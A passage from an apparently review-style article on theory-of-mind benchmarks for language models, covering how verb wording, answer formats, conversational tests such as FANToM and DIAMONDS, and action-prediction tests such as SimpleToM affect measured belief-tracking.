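| 13 billion parameters | thinks | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| 32 billion parameters | goes to get | 83% | 75% | 58 |
| 32 billion parameters | thinks | 98% | 35% | 33 |

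After "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model almost always named the object's real location. After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually named the place where the object had been, whether or not the character had watched it move, so its 94% score on false beliefs is almost no evidence that it tracks what the character knows. "Thinks" was the more revealing wording for the 7-billion model and "goes to get" for the two larger ones, because answers that hardly vary show little about what a model tracks.

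The table also helps explain why larger models do worse on true beliefs. Larger models favoured the original place more, whatever the ending, and "thinks" strengthened that tendency. The verb can't be the whole reason, because accuracy on true beliefs also fell with size after "goes to get", from 100% to 90% to 75%. With that ending, accuracy on false beliefs rose by more than accuracy on true beliefs fell, so the larger models were better at telling the two situations apart.

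Later training changed how much the verb mattered. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested a suggestion that training a model to be helpful resembles the social pressure on people to take account of each other's perspective. Across their sample, the verb mattered less for instruction-tuned models than for base models, because the instruction-tuned models did better on false-belief stories ending in "goes to get". Reasoning models did worse on those stories, so the verb mattered more for them. However, the reasoning models came from only two families and had no chance to write out their working.

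### A "thinks" direction inside the model

To find out what drives the effect, Kouwenhoven and colleagues intervened in the workings of one model, the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. The researchers took pairs of passages that were identical except for the last sentence and recorded these numbers at the final word. They subtracted the "goes to get" numbers from the "thinks" numbers and averaged the results to get a direction that represents the difference between the endings. They could then add or subtract this direction while the model read a new passage. For each story they tested, they calculated the direction from the other 11, so it couldn't carry information about that story.

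The technique worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the direction to passages that ended in "goes to get" raised the model's accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as if the passages had ended in "thinks". Subtracting it from passages that ended in "thinks" had the opposite effect. Contrary to this pattern, adding the direction to false-belief passages that already ended in "thinks" lowered accuracy, perhaps because too large a change disrupts the model.

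This is good evidence that the last sentence causes the change in answers. It is weaker evidence that the verb "thinks" does, because the endings differ in other ways. One says the book "is in" a place, and the other says John "goes to get" it from a place. "John goes to get the book from the basket" can sound like a report of where the book is, so some of the effect may come from "goes to get" making the model more likely to name the real location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept that they need to test more verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". They also suggest asking factual questions while the direction is switched on, to show whether the direction changes what the model takes a character to believe or only makes the model name the original place more often.

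### Why "thinks" suggests a mistake

Both research teams explain the effect by the difference between "think" and "know". Kouwenhoven and colleagues compare two sentences:

- Alex thinks that Bo went to the store.
- Alex knows that Bo went to the store.

Saying that Alex "knows" Bo has gone commits the speaker to Bo having gone, but saying that Alex "thinks" so does not. A speaker who was sure that Bo had gone would normally choose "knows", so a listener who hears "thinks" can infer that the speaker either isn't sure or believes that Alex is wrong. Linguists call this inference an anti-presupposition.

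Now suppose that John has watched Anna move the book from the box to the basket, and the narrator goes on, "John thinks the book is in the". The narrator knows where the book is and could have written "knows" if John were right, so "thinks" suggests that John may be wrong. That makes "box" a plausible completion, even though John saw the book go into the basket.

A model could learn this association from text, provided it also tracks whether the belief is true. Trott and colleagues suggest that this is why models match people on the "thinks" effect but not on the effect of knowledge. The "thinks" effect depends on how writers use the word, while the effect of knowledge may require a reader to work out the situation and who knows what.

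### Competent reading or a shortcut

The reaction to "thinks" is arguably competent use of language. People react the same way, and the inference is itself about a mind, since it starts from what the narrator must know to have chosen one verb over another. A reader who ignored the cue would miss something that writers often convey.

The reaction is still a problem for the test, which is meant to measure whether the reader can work out John's belief from what he saw. If the verb supplies the false-belief answer, a model can give it without taking account of whether John was in the room. A competent reader would also give the verb much less weight than an outright statement that John watched the move. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave the verb too much weight. When the character had watched the move, changing the ending to "thinks" raised the share of answers that named the original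 place from 10% to 81%, multiplying the odds by about 37. The model seems to have relied on the cue much more than people did, though the comparison is rough because the figure of 2.8 for people covers both kinds of story.

Children may have a similar difficulty. Yazdi and colleagues gave 70 preschoolers the true-belief story, and 11 got only the "think" question wrong, while 3 got only the "look first" question wrong. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür similarly think that older children who fail true-belief questions suspect a trick, since people seldom ask what someone believes unless that person could be mistaken. In one of their experiments, children had no trouble with the question once the experimenter introduced it as a "baby question".

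Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested this view against the rival view that children follow a fixed rule about who has missed something. They gave the stories to 165 children aged four to seven. In the key condition, one character knew where the object was and another was mistaken. This contrast made it sensible to ask about the well-informed character. That character still went away and came back, so a child who followed the rule would predict that both characters would get the location wrong. Children who could pass a false-belief task generally answered both questions correctly, even though the story was more complicated.

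William Fabricius, who proposed the rule, replied in 2026 that only the oldest children had performed as the conversational explanation predicts, and that the 4½-year-olds were at chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that Fabricius had included children who failed the false-belief task. Among those who passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. They concede that they had not planned this analysis and that the main results gave some support to both sides. They also leave open a compromise in which young children can reason about beliefs but sometimes fall back on the rule.

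Researchers could test language models with the two-character story, in which a second character is mistaken. Adding this character should improve answers about true beliefs if the model's errors arise because a question about belief seems pointless unless somebody is mistaken. It should make little difference if the model has only learned to follow "thinks" with an object's original location.

None of the models in these two studies was a frontier model, and the largest had about 70 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues left out closed models, which they expect might do better, because companies reveal too little about how they train them. But small models that answer without reasoning are not the only ones that tend to treat a well-informed character as mistaken. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini also did far better on questions about false beliefs than on questions about true ones in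 the reworded ToMi stories.

### Answering freely or choosing from a list

The answer format can change a model's score as much as the verb does. In *ToMChallenges*, Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) asked three OpenAI models the same questions in six formats, including multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and free response. On stories about mislabelled containers, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 95% with multiple choice but 37% with free response. GPT-4's scores varied much less, from 84% to 92% across the six formats. These scores are averages that include some questions about plain facts.

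GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely gave the wrong belief in open-ended answers. In the two most open formats, Ma and colleagues counted 114 answers about these stories that drew no conclusion, and none that credited a character with knowledge she couldn't have. With only two options, the model couldn't avoid drawing a conclusion. Its noncommittal answers resemble the caution that Strachan and colleagues found in GPT-4's answers about tactless remarks.

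The wording may have encouraged some of that caution. In the example Ma and colleagues print, a bag labelled "plate" contains a vest, and the belief questions begin "After Juanita opened the bag". When they ask what Juanita would expect to find, the intended answer is a plate. But she can see the vest once she has opened the bag, so a careful reader might well hesitate.

Newer models can be just as sensitive to format. You et al. made a multiple-choice version of HopToM, their benchmark of questions with up to five nested beliefs. Each question has seven options: the correct place, five other places from the story and "I don't know", which is never correct. The wrong places can include the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer nested beliefs. The team asked four models 900 questions about the prose stories in both the original and multiple-choice formats, without extended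 reasoning.

A model could gain from the options by guessing whenever it would otherwise have been wrong. If its free-text accuracy is *a*, and it picks at random among the six places for every question it can't answer, its expected score is

a + (1 − a)/6

The last column of the table gives this figure for each model.

| Model | Own words | Seven options | Own words plus random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
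| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.4% | 58.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% | 45.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% | 46.8% |

Gemini's gain is about what random guessing would produce, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the options helped the model reason. GPT-6 Sol's small gain could easily be chance. Neither chance nor guessing can explain Claude's gain. Even if Claude kept every answer it had right, it must have picked the correct option for almost nine in ten of the questions it had got wrong when answering in its own words.

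Answer options can help a reader choose correctly by elimination. A reader who can't work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks may still see that Carol could never have known about the oven, and rule it out. Each place the reader rules out makes a correct choice more likely, and if only one is left, the reader has the answer without working through the whole chain of beliefs. Options can also help more legitimately, by showing a model what kind of answer the question requires.

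Claude's result remains puzzling. On the main questions, which have no known shortcut through a single event, it scored 89.2% when given the options but only 59.6% when it had to reason step by step and then answer in its own words. The way the researchers chose the wrong places to offer as options may have left a pattern that Claude could use. A simple check would be to show Claude the options without the story, since a model that still did well could not be relying on anyone's beliefs.

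The more direct evidence of elimination comes from two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which gained about 12 percentage points each. You et al. stopped the models from using the paragraph that settles the answer and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For Qwen's correct free-text answers, the logarithm of the probability fell by 12.5 on average. When the options were shown, it fell by 4.0, and on fifth-order questions by only about 1, which leaves the answer with more than a third of its original probability. This suggests that Qwen could often choose correctly on the hardest questions with little help from the crucial paragraph. Across all orders, though, that paragraph mattered more than any other for about three-quarters of both models' correct choices.

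Multiple-choice options can also lower a model's score. Gemma and Qwen both favoured option A, although each letter was correct equally often. A model with this bias will sometimes pick a wrong option even when it could have named the right place without options. You et al. did not run this analysis on DeepSeek, so the reason for its lower score is uncertain. Most of the loss came on the control questions, where its accuracy fell from 38.8% to 26.0%. The option "I don't know" may have contributed, since choosing it always counts as an error.

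Tong et al. ask each question with the options in several orders, which reduces the effect of a preference for one letter but doesn't stop a model from reaching the answer by elimination. You et al. therefore use free-text answers for their main results. The answer format affects which model looks better at nested beliefs. GPT-6 Sol scores 21 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 when they answer in their own words, but 34 points lower when they choose from a list.

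## Reading a conversation and saying who knows what

A transcript has no narrator to say that John left the room, so the reader has to notice from what the speakers say that someone has left, work out what that person missed, and check whether anyone repeats it later.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) describe *FANToM* as the first theory-of-mind benchmark to use conversations. They avoided stories because narrators tend to reveal too much, for example by stating that Carlos did not see someone move an apple and so doesn't know where it is.

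### Kailey goes for coffee

FANToM has about 10,000 questions on 256 small-talk conversations about topics such as pets or retirement. Two or three people start talking, and others may join, up to a total of five. When the subject changes, a program picks someone to leave or return, with a reason from a list of 64, such as an expiring parking meter. A version of GPT-3 wrote the dialogue, with instructions to make each departure and return clear from what people say and not to repeat earlier details once someone had come back.

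In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. Kailey comes back and asks what they are discussing, but nobody mentions the breed again. GPT-4 identified what Kailey had missed and wrote a factual question about it: "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" Kim and colleagues then wrote six kinds of question based on that fact.

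| Question | Form of the answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Own words | She doesn't know |
| The same question | Choice of "golden retriever" or "does not know" | She doesn't know |
| Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does David know the correct answer? | Yes or no, for each person | Yes (for Kailey, no) |
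| Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does Sally know this? | Yes or no, for each person | Yes (for Kailey, no) |

The model has to find the breed itself when asked who can answer, but when asked who has access to the information, it already has the breed and only needs to work out who heard it.

Kailey has no belief about the dog's breed, so this scenario tests whether a model recognises ignorance rather than a false belief. Phillips and Norby criticised the false-belief task for leaving out cases like this. Treating every returning character as mistaken would help a model little here, because the tempting mistake is to assume that Kailey knows the breed.

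### Every question right

All six kinds of question depend on who heard Linda. A model that has worked out who heard her should get them all right, so Kim and colleagues report an "All" score, the share of scenarios in which the model makes no mistake. When they compare models with people, they leave out of this score the belief question that models answer in their own words.

| Who answered | "All" score |
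|---|---|
| Computer science students | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, given the whole conversation | 4.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on other FANToM topics | 53.7% |

Except in the fourth row, the models read only the part of the conversation around the person's absence and return.

An "All" score can't be higher than the score on the hardest kind of question. The students scored 90.6% on their hardest kind and 87.5% on "All", so their mistakes fell mostly in the same few scenarios. GPT-4 scored 73.3% on the two-option belief question and 36.4% on its hardest list question, but only 12.3% on "All". It often answered one question about a scenario correctly and another wrongly, although both depended on the same fact. Kim and colleagues call this "illusory" theory of mind.

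In 2026 a researcher tested newer models on 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix. GPT-5.5's "All" score was 67.4%, nearly three-quarters of the way from GPT-4's score to the students'. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The comparison with 2023 is approximate because a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the new answers, whereas Kim and colleagues used simple text-matching programs.

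The remaining 20 points are also hard to interpret. The human figure comes from only 32 question sets, 28 of them fully correct, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also had fewer chances to go wrong. Kim and colleagues gave them the two-option belief question and the two list questions, but not the yes/no questions, which seemed redundant after the lists. A model has to answer those as well, for nearly four people on average and for both the fact and the access to it, which makes about 11 answers instead of three. Suppose that someone gets 95% of answers right and that the mistakes are independent. The chance of a perfect set is

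0.95^3 ≈ 0.86 with three answers, and 0.95^11 ≈ 0.57 with eleven.

This exaggerates the effect, because someone who understands who was present will usually get the whole set right. But part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the students may still come from the number of questions.

Reasoning before answering seems to help most when scoring requires a model to get everything right. De Haan and colleagues collected benchmark results from earlier work and found that reasoning models had their largest lead over other models on FANToM. They attribute this lead to that requirement.

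Newer results exist only for single questions. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,805 two-option questions from FANToM. GPT-5.6 Luna got 72.2% right, less than a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which got 77.6%. This ranking is so unexpected that the scores are a poor guide to progress. They also can't be compared with "All" scores.

### Too many names or too few

In 2023, models asked to list who knew a piece of information more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. Telling them to think step by step reduced the first error but, for most models, increased the second.

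Both errors appeared again in the 2026 rerun. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins only afterwards, but Claude Opus 4.8 treated him as if he had heard the story. In another, Tatianna tells Cheyenne, Jada and Cash how she has used her hard experiences to help others, and Jada replies in front of Cash. GPT-5.5 would not count Cash as knowing this without an explicit statement that he had taken it in. This kind of error sharply lowers a list score, because one missing name makes the whole list wrong. GPT-4 similarly avoided concluding that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new.

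In 2023, GPT-4 scored 90.3% on yes/no questions about whether a person had access to a piece of information, but only 36.4% when it had to list everyone who did. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the yes/no score is an F1 score, which takes account of both false alarms and misses. Some of the difference arises because a list counted only if it was completely right. But if GPT-4 judged an average of nearly four people per list, each with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes, it would still get about two-thirds of the lists right, well above its actual score. Perhaps a yes/no question helps by naming a person, while a model writing a list has to consider each person without that cue.

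The newer models also did better on the two-option belief question than on the lists. The students did almost equally well on both, scoring 93.8% and 90.6%.

Giving a model two options doesn't always make a question easier. The version of GPT-3 that wrote the conversations picked the right belief only 17.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues deliberately wrote wrong options that shared more words with the conversation than the right ones did. For example, Linda said "golden retriever", so a model that favors words from the conversation will choose the wrong option that mentions it.

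### Collin greets Nina as Elena

Some answers marked wrong may be reasonable. In one FANToM conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. After Elena leaves, Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't, because she wasn't there when he explained it. A model in the 2026 rerun answered that Collin thinks she does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

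The model's answer is at least as good as the official one. An error by the program that generated the dialogue created a false belief about who someone is, and the model's answer reflects this. The answer key is based only on who was present.

An example printed by Kim and colleagues also has a doubtful answer key. While Gina is away, Anna says that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. After Gina returns, Anna says she likes upbeat songs when she works out. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with music. Gina might well think so, but she might equally have no opinion about how Anna got through the hard workouts.

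Crowdworkers checked the answers to the two-option belief questions, and Kim and colleagues removed the sets that workers marked as wrong, about 8.6% of the total. Neither the Nina question nor the Gina question was removed. A perfect reader might therefore score below 100%, and the students may have lost marks this way too. A grader who also looked at a model's reasons could distinguish an answer like the one about Nina from a real failure to notice who was in the room.

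### The same events as prose and as dialogue

Low scores on FANToM in 2023 could suggest that conversations are harder for models to follow than stories. HopToM, the benchmark with up to five nested beliefs per question, allows a fairer comparison because each of its 100 sequences of events appears both as prose and as a script, with the same questions and answers.

You and colleagues report accuracy on the main questions for both forms together and for prose alone. Each form has 500 of these questions, so the combined figure is the average of the two, and the dialogue score follows from

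dialogue = 2 × combined − prose

For GPT-6 Sol, this gives 2 × 56.2 − 55.4 = 57.0. The values in the table's last column were calculated this way and are not in the study.

| Model | Combined | Prose | Dialogue (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.2% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 35.2% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.2% | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.0% | 34.2% | 33.8% |

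If both sets of published figures come from the same answers, three models did slightly better on the dialogues and one did slightly worse. The largest difference, for Gemini, is 22 questions out of 500. These results don't suggest that dialogue is harder for models.

HopToM's scripts, however, have stage directions, which can supply some of the information a narrator would give. FANToM's conversations have only what people say, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of the text's layout than about the effect of having no narrator. A researcher could isolate the narrator's effect by adding a line of narration to a FANToM conversation saying that Kailey was out of the room when Linda named the breed.

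FANToM's conversations are also longer than a typical vignette. Even the shortened ones average roughly 300 words over almost 14 turns, compared with little more than 20 words for a story in ToMi. The complete conversations run to about 540 words and include several subjects that don't matter for the question. GPT-4's "All" score fell from 12.3% on the shortened conversations to 4.5% on the complete ones. Since 540 words is not long for a language model, the difficulty was probably finding the relevant part.

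But the scoring made the biggest difference. On the same short conversations, GPT-4 got 73.3% on the two-option belief question and 12.3% on the "All" score. A reader who compares the 12.3% with a pass rate on single questions about Sally and Anne will greatly overestimate the effect of dialogue.

Nesting one character's beliefs inside another's seems to add little difficulty in FANToM. GPT-4 got 63.8% of first-order belief questions right and 66.7% of second-order ones. This fits You et al.'s idea of effective order. For example, Linda saw Kailey leave, so knowing that Kailey was absent is enough to work out both what Kailey knows and what Linda thinks Kailey knows.

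### A budget that changes while Chen is out

Someone who misses part of a conversation may go on believing something that is no longer true. *DIAMONDS* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) contains 584 group discussions in which someone misses a change to a number. In one, a group is planning a science fair. Alex needs 15 handouts at $2 each, then raises the number to 20 while Chen is away. The right answer to a question about the total funding from Chen's point of view is therefore $10 lower than the real total. The question tests whether a model can track Chen's false belief, rather than a gap in Chen's knowledge. The answer may not appear anywhere in the conversation, so a model can't rely on copying it.

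The researchers randomly chose who left and when each number changed, so they knew what each person had heard. A language model then turned this plan into dialogue. The table shows how often models gave the right number.

| Question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The real total | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| The total according to someone who heard everything relevant | 78.4% | 54.8% |
| The total according to someone who missed a change | 28.1% | 21.0% |

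Claude's score barely fell when it took the point of view of a person who had missed nothing. Claude could usually add up the same kind of figures, so arithmetic can't explain the drop to 28.1% either. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to ignore information in the text that the person never heard. GPT-4o had an additional problem, because its score fell by 19 points even when the person had missed nothing.

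These results are the reverse of those on the reworded ToMi stories, where o1-preview and o3-mini did far better on false beliefs than on true ones. So the models don't have one fixed bias towards treating people as mistaken. The familiar plot of a short story about a moved object suggests that someone is mistaken, but no such plot suggests Chen's outdated figure in a budget meeting, where the latest number is the obvious one to use.

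Irrelevant numbers lowered accuracy less than a person's absence did. When Ghosh and colleagues added such numbers, Claude's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.8% on the real total and from 55.1% to 50.5% on questions about what a participant thinks. GPT-4o's accuracy on the real total fell by about 8 points. These distractions may therefore explain a little of the difficulty of conversations, but not most of it.

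Five graduate students checked a sample of 66 items and found about 91% of the answers valid. An error rate of about 9% is too low to explain a 50-point fall. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

Models have similar trouble with what one person used to believe. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested six models on conversations in which someone changes their mind. In one conversation, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day, and the manager explains that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. On average, the models answered 63.9% of questions correctly about what a person believed after such a change, but only 27.7% about what the person had believed before it. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

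The smaller Llama models scored only 12% to 16% on the earlier belief, well below chance. They probably chose the current belief, which is one of the options in the example. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the way recent information interferes with older memories in people. The error also resembles the DIAMONDs result, because in both cases the models gave the latest information in the text when asked about someone who didn't have it, or didn't have it yet. None of the six models was a frontier model, and a language model, not a person, checked that each question could be answered from the conversation.

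### Thoughts that the other speaker can't see

People in a conversation can also misunderstand each other even when no one has left the room. Bob may think Alice is relieved when she is frustrated. To test for these misunderstandings, a researcher needs to know what the speakers really think, which an ordinary transcript doesn't show.

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) got around this by having two copies of a Llama 3 model talk to each other, each playing a character with its own goals and personality. Before every line, each copy wrote a thought in brackets that the other never saw, starting with words such as "I feel" or "I think that she wants". The researchers then removed the thoughts from the conversation and used each one as the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The wrong options were other thoughts the same character had during the conversation.

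The questions cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. About 800 of the 5,400 concern a character who has misread the other's state of mind. The table compares GPT-4o mini with people on some sets of these questions. Guessing would get 25% of answers right.

| What the question is about | GPT-4o mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| What a character thinks | 76.3% | 87.5% |
| What one character thinks the other thinks | 65.2% | 87.5% |
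| A mistake about what the other thinks | 60.2% | 84.4% |
| A mistake about what the other knows | 58.6% | 93.8% |
| A mistake about what the other feels | 72.0% | 71.9% |

The model did far worse than people on mistakes about knowledge but just as well on mistakes about emotion. A single score for "false belief" would hide that difference. Each human figure comes from only 32 questions, so one answer is worth about 3 percentage points.

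Using a model's written thought as the answer key has a weakness, because what the character says may not reveal that thought. Shinoda and colleagues therefore kept only questions that both a majority of crowdworkers and GPT-4o mini judged valid. This gives GPT-4o mini an advantage, since it was later tested on questions it had helped choose. Llama models also have an advantage, because one of them wrote the conversations. Llama 3.1 70B had the best overall score of the models, 77.9%, compared with 87.3% for people.

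ToMATO seems to contain fewer accidental clues than FANToM. Shinoda and colleagues looked for words that appear unusually often in right or wrong options. Such words made up 1.2% of the options' vocabulary in ToMATO and 4.5% in FANToM.

Scores on ToMATO depend heavily on how the test is run. Shinoda and colleagues report 55.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chung and colleagues, who used about a quarter of the questions, report 81.6% for a 2023 version of the same model, almost equal to GPT-5.6 Luna's 81.9%. The choice of questions could account for some of the 26-point gap, but the gap is too large for scores from the two studies to be compared directly.

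### Real telephone calls

Language models wrote all the conversations described so far. Real speakers interrupt, contradict themselves and leave things unsaid. Even when nobody leaves the conversation, one speaker can know something the others don't because that speaker hasn't mentioned it yet.

Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, made a test called Common-ToM from recorded telephone calls. In one call, A asks B, "And now are you not smoking?" and B replies, "No. I am smoking." Only B knows this until the reply, after which both know it and each knows that the other does. It is then part of their common ground, which is what the speakers take each other to believe. The researchers ask yes/no questions about what the speakers believe before and after the reply, with up to three nested beliefs.

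GPT-4 got 63.4% right, when guessing would give about 50%. Two graduate students got 80.0% of a sample of 60 questions. Some of the difficulty comes from the wording. One question about the smoking call is whether B believes that A believes it is "certainly not true that B is now not smoking". Readers have to untangle the negatives as well as track the beliefs, which may explain why even the students missed one question in five.

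The evidence is also thin. The benchmark has only four calls, three of them set aside for training, so all the test questions are about a single conversation.

As with FANToM, average accuracy doesn't show how consistent a model is. A small Mistral model got every question about a given fact right 20% of the time. Training it on the other calls raised this to 61%, but raised accuracy on single questions by only about 3 points. Soubki and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained model works quite differently. But it may only have learned that A's belief usually matches B's belief about A's belief, so the same answer usually works for both. A model following that rule would get whole groups of questions right or wrong together.

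### From a state of mind to the next thing said

Knowing what someone thinks helps to predict what they will say. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer what speakers think and predict what comes next, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade people to give to charity. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation and picks the description that fits a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the other, it sees only a list of these mental states and picks how the conversation continues. Each question has four options.

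Most of the 14 models did well on the first task and very badly on the second. On the counselling conversations, GPT-5 scored 93.5% on the first task and 14.7% on the second, and DeepSeek V3 scored 96.7% and 10.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with 97.7% and 83.1%. A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample of the prediction task correctly, so the task is possible, at least for an expert.

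Guessing would give a score of 25%, so something must have drawn the models that scored 10% to 15% to the wrong options. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the real continuation closely, and it had also written the descriptions of the speakers' mental states, so an invented reply may match the description better than what the person actually said. When Yadav and colleagues replaced the wrong options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose to 94.9%. The models could connect a state of mind with a suitable topic, but most couldn't choose between several replies on the same topic.

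Untrained participants got only 24% to 32% right on the first task, around the level of guessing, even though the professional verifiers who checked the answers had almost always agreed with one another. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored about the same as the participants, while the strongest models scored at least 60 points higher. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the participants lost concentration over long, specialised conversations. If so, the strongest models' lead is weak evidence of how well people in general understand such conversations.

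## Acting on what others believe

Most of the models that Yadav and colleagues tested could identify a speaker's state of mind but could not predict what the speaker would say next. Researchers have found similar gaps in tasks without conversation. A model may identify a character's belief correctly but fail to use it when predicting the character's actions or choosing its own.

This can happen because a question such as "Where does John think the book is?" mentions John's belief, so the model doesn't have to work out that it matters. Wagner, Alon and colleagues, in *Mind Your Theory*, divide theory-of-mind tasks into two steps: deciding whether, and how deeply, to think about someone's mind, and then drawing the right inference. They argue that much of the work on language models overlooks the first step. A model that has to predict John's next move, or decide whether to warn him, must take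 that step without being told to.

People, too, sometimes fail to use what they know about another person's mind. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist Ian Apperly, who distinguishes inferring what someone knows from storing that information and using it. In a laboratory task Apperly discusses, adults follow a director's requests for objects and often pick one that the director can't see. Most of them could presumably have said what the director saw if asked.

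Testing whether a model can use what someone believes is still a valuable check on whether it inferred the belief. If a model has inferred that John thinks the book is in the box, it can use that to predict where he will look, to decide whether to warn him, and to judge whether he was foolish to look there. A model that has only learned which word tends to follow "John thinks the book is in the" has learned nothing it can use for these tasks. But a failure doesn't prove that the inference was missing, because acting also depends on what John wants, the downsides of each option and whether the model took him into account.

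The classic tests already require models to predict behaviour, specifically where the character will look. Models may do well on this prediction because it is part of the familiar plot. The newer tests require actions that aren't in the Sally-Anne story.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Each story in SimpleToM has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The story never says that Mary doesn't know about the mould. A reader has to infer it from the fact that nobody can see into a closed can. Three questions follow:

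- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Language models wrote 3,600 such stories about ten kinds of everyday situations, including second-hand sales, locked devices and misleading labels. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three crowdworkers all accepted and tested 21 models, five of which appear in the table. Every question has two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right.

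| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o scored far below chance on the third question because it usually answered that the purchase was unreasonable, as if Mary had known about the mould. GPT-5, a newer reasoning model, got almost every question about knowledge right but missed more than a third of the questions about behaviour.

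One of GPT-4o's written answers shows how this can go wrong. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control to avoid a bite, which assumes that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the toolbox. The models in the DIAMONDs study made a similar mistake when they described Chen's view of the budget using a figure that Chen had never heard.

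The word "reasonable" is ambiguous, because buying mouldy crisps is a bad choice given the facts but a sensible one given what Mary knows. Gu and colleagues tried several wordings of the question on three strong models, and none raised accuracy above 30%. People answered all three kinds of question fairly consistently on a sample of 50 stories, so they seem to have understood the word as intended. The question about behaviour is better evidence of a gap because it doesn't have this ambiguity.

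### How much help the models need

Gu and colleagues also tried giving the models hints. The table shows accuracy on the questions about behaviour and about reasonableness, in that order.

| Help | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5%, 15.3% | 67.0%, 24.9% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8%, 39.2% | 77.2%, 39.4% |
| A reminder of the model's own answer about what Mary knows | 82.8%, 42.2% | 96.9%, 84.1% |
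| Step by step, thinking about what each person is aware of | 87.4%, 86.7% | 92.7%, 77.8% |
| The reminder and the advice about awareness together | 93.5%, 94.7% | 96.9%, 96.5% |

Advice to consider what people were aware of helped the models much more than general encouragement to reason. That fits Wagner and colleagues' first step, since the models could use the information when prompted to consider it.

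The gains are hard to interpret because the main character is unaware of the problem in every story. The right answers are always that she doesn't know, that she will carry on as normal, and that doing so is reasonable. A model that assumed everyone was ignorant would get full marks, and a hint about awareness might push a model towards that assumption. Gu and colleagues left out true-belief stories because a reader can answer those from the facts alone, but such stories would catch a model that always assumes ignorance. In a true-belief version of the mould story, Mary could see the mould through a clear lid, and the right prediction would be that she reports it.

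This weakness doesn't explain the original failures. A model that assumed ignorance would have done well without any hints.

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) asked whether small models are unable to apply what they infer or are able to but don't. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 99.4% on questions about what a character knows and 28.9% on questions about what she will do. Reminding the model of her state of mind raised its score on what she will do to 63.2%. Showing it a similar question with its answer raised that score to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on the "reasonable" questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. This drop suggests that the example didn't teach the model to take the character's point of view, which should have raised both scores.

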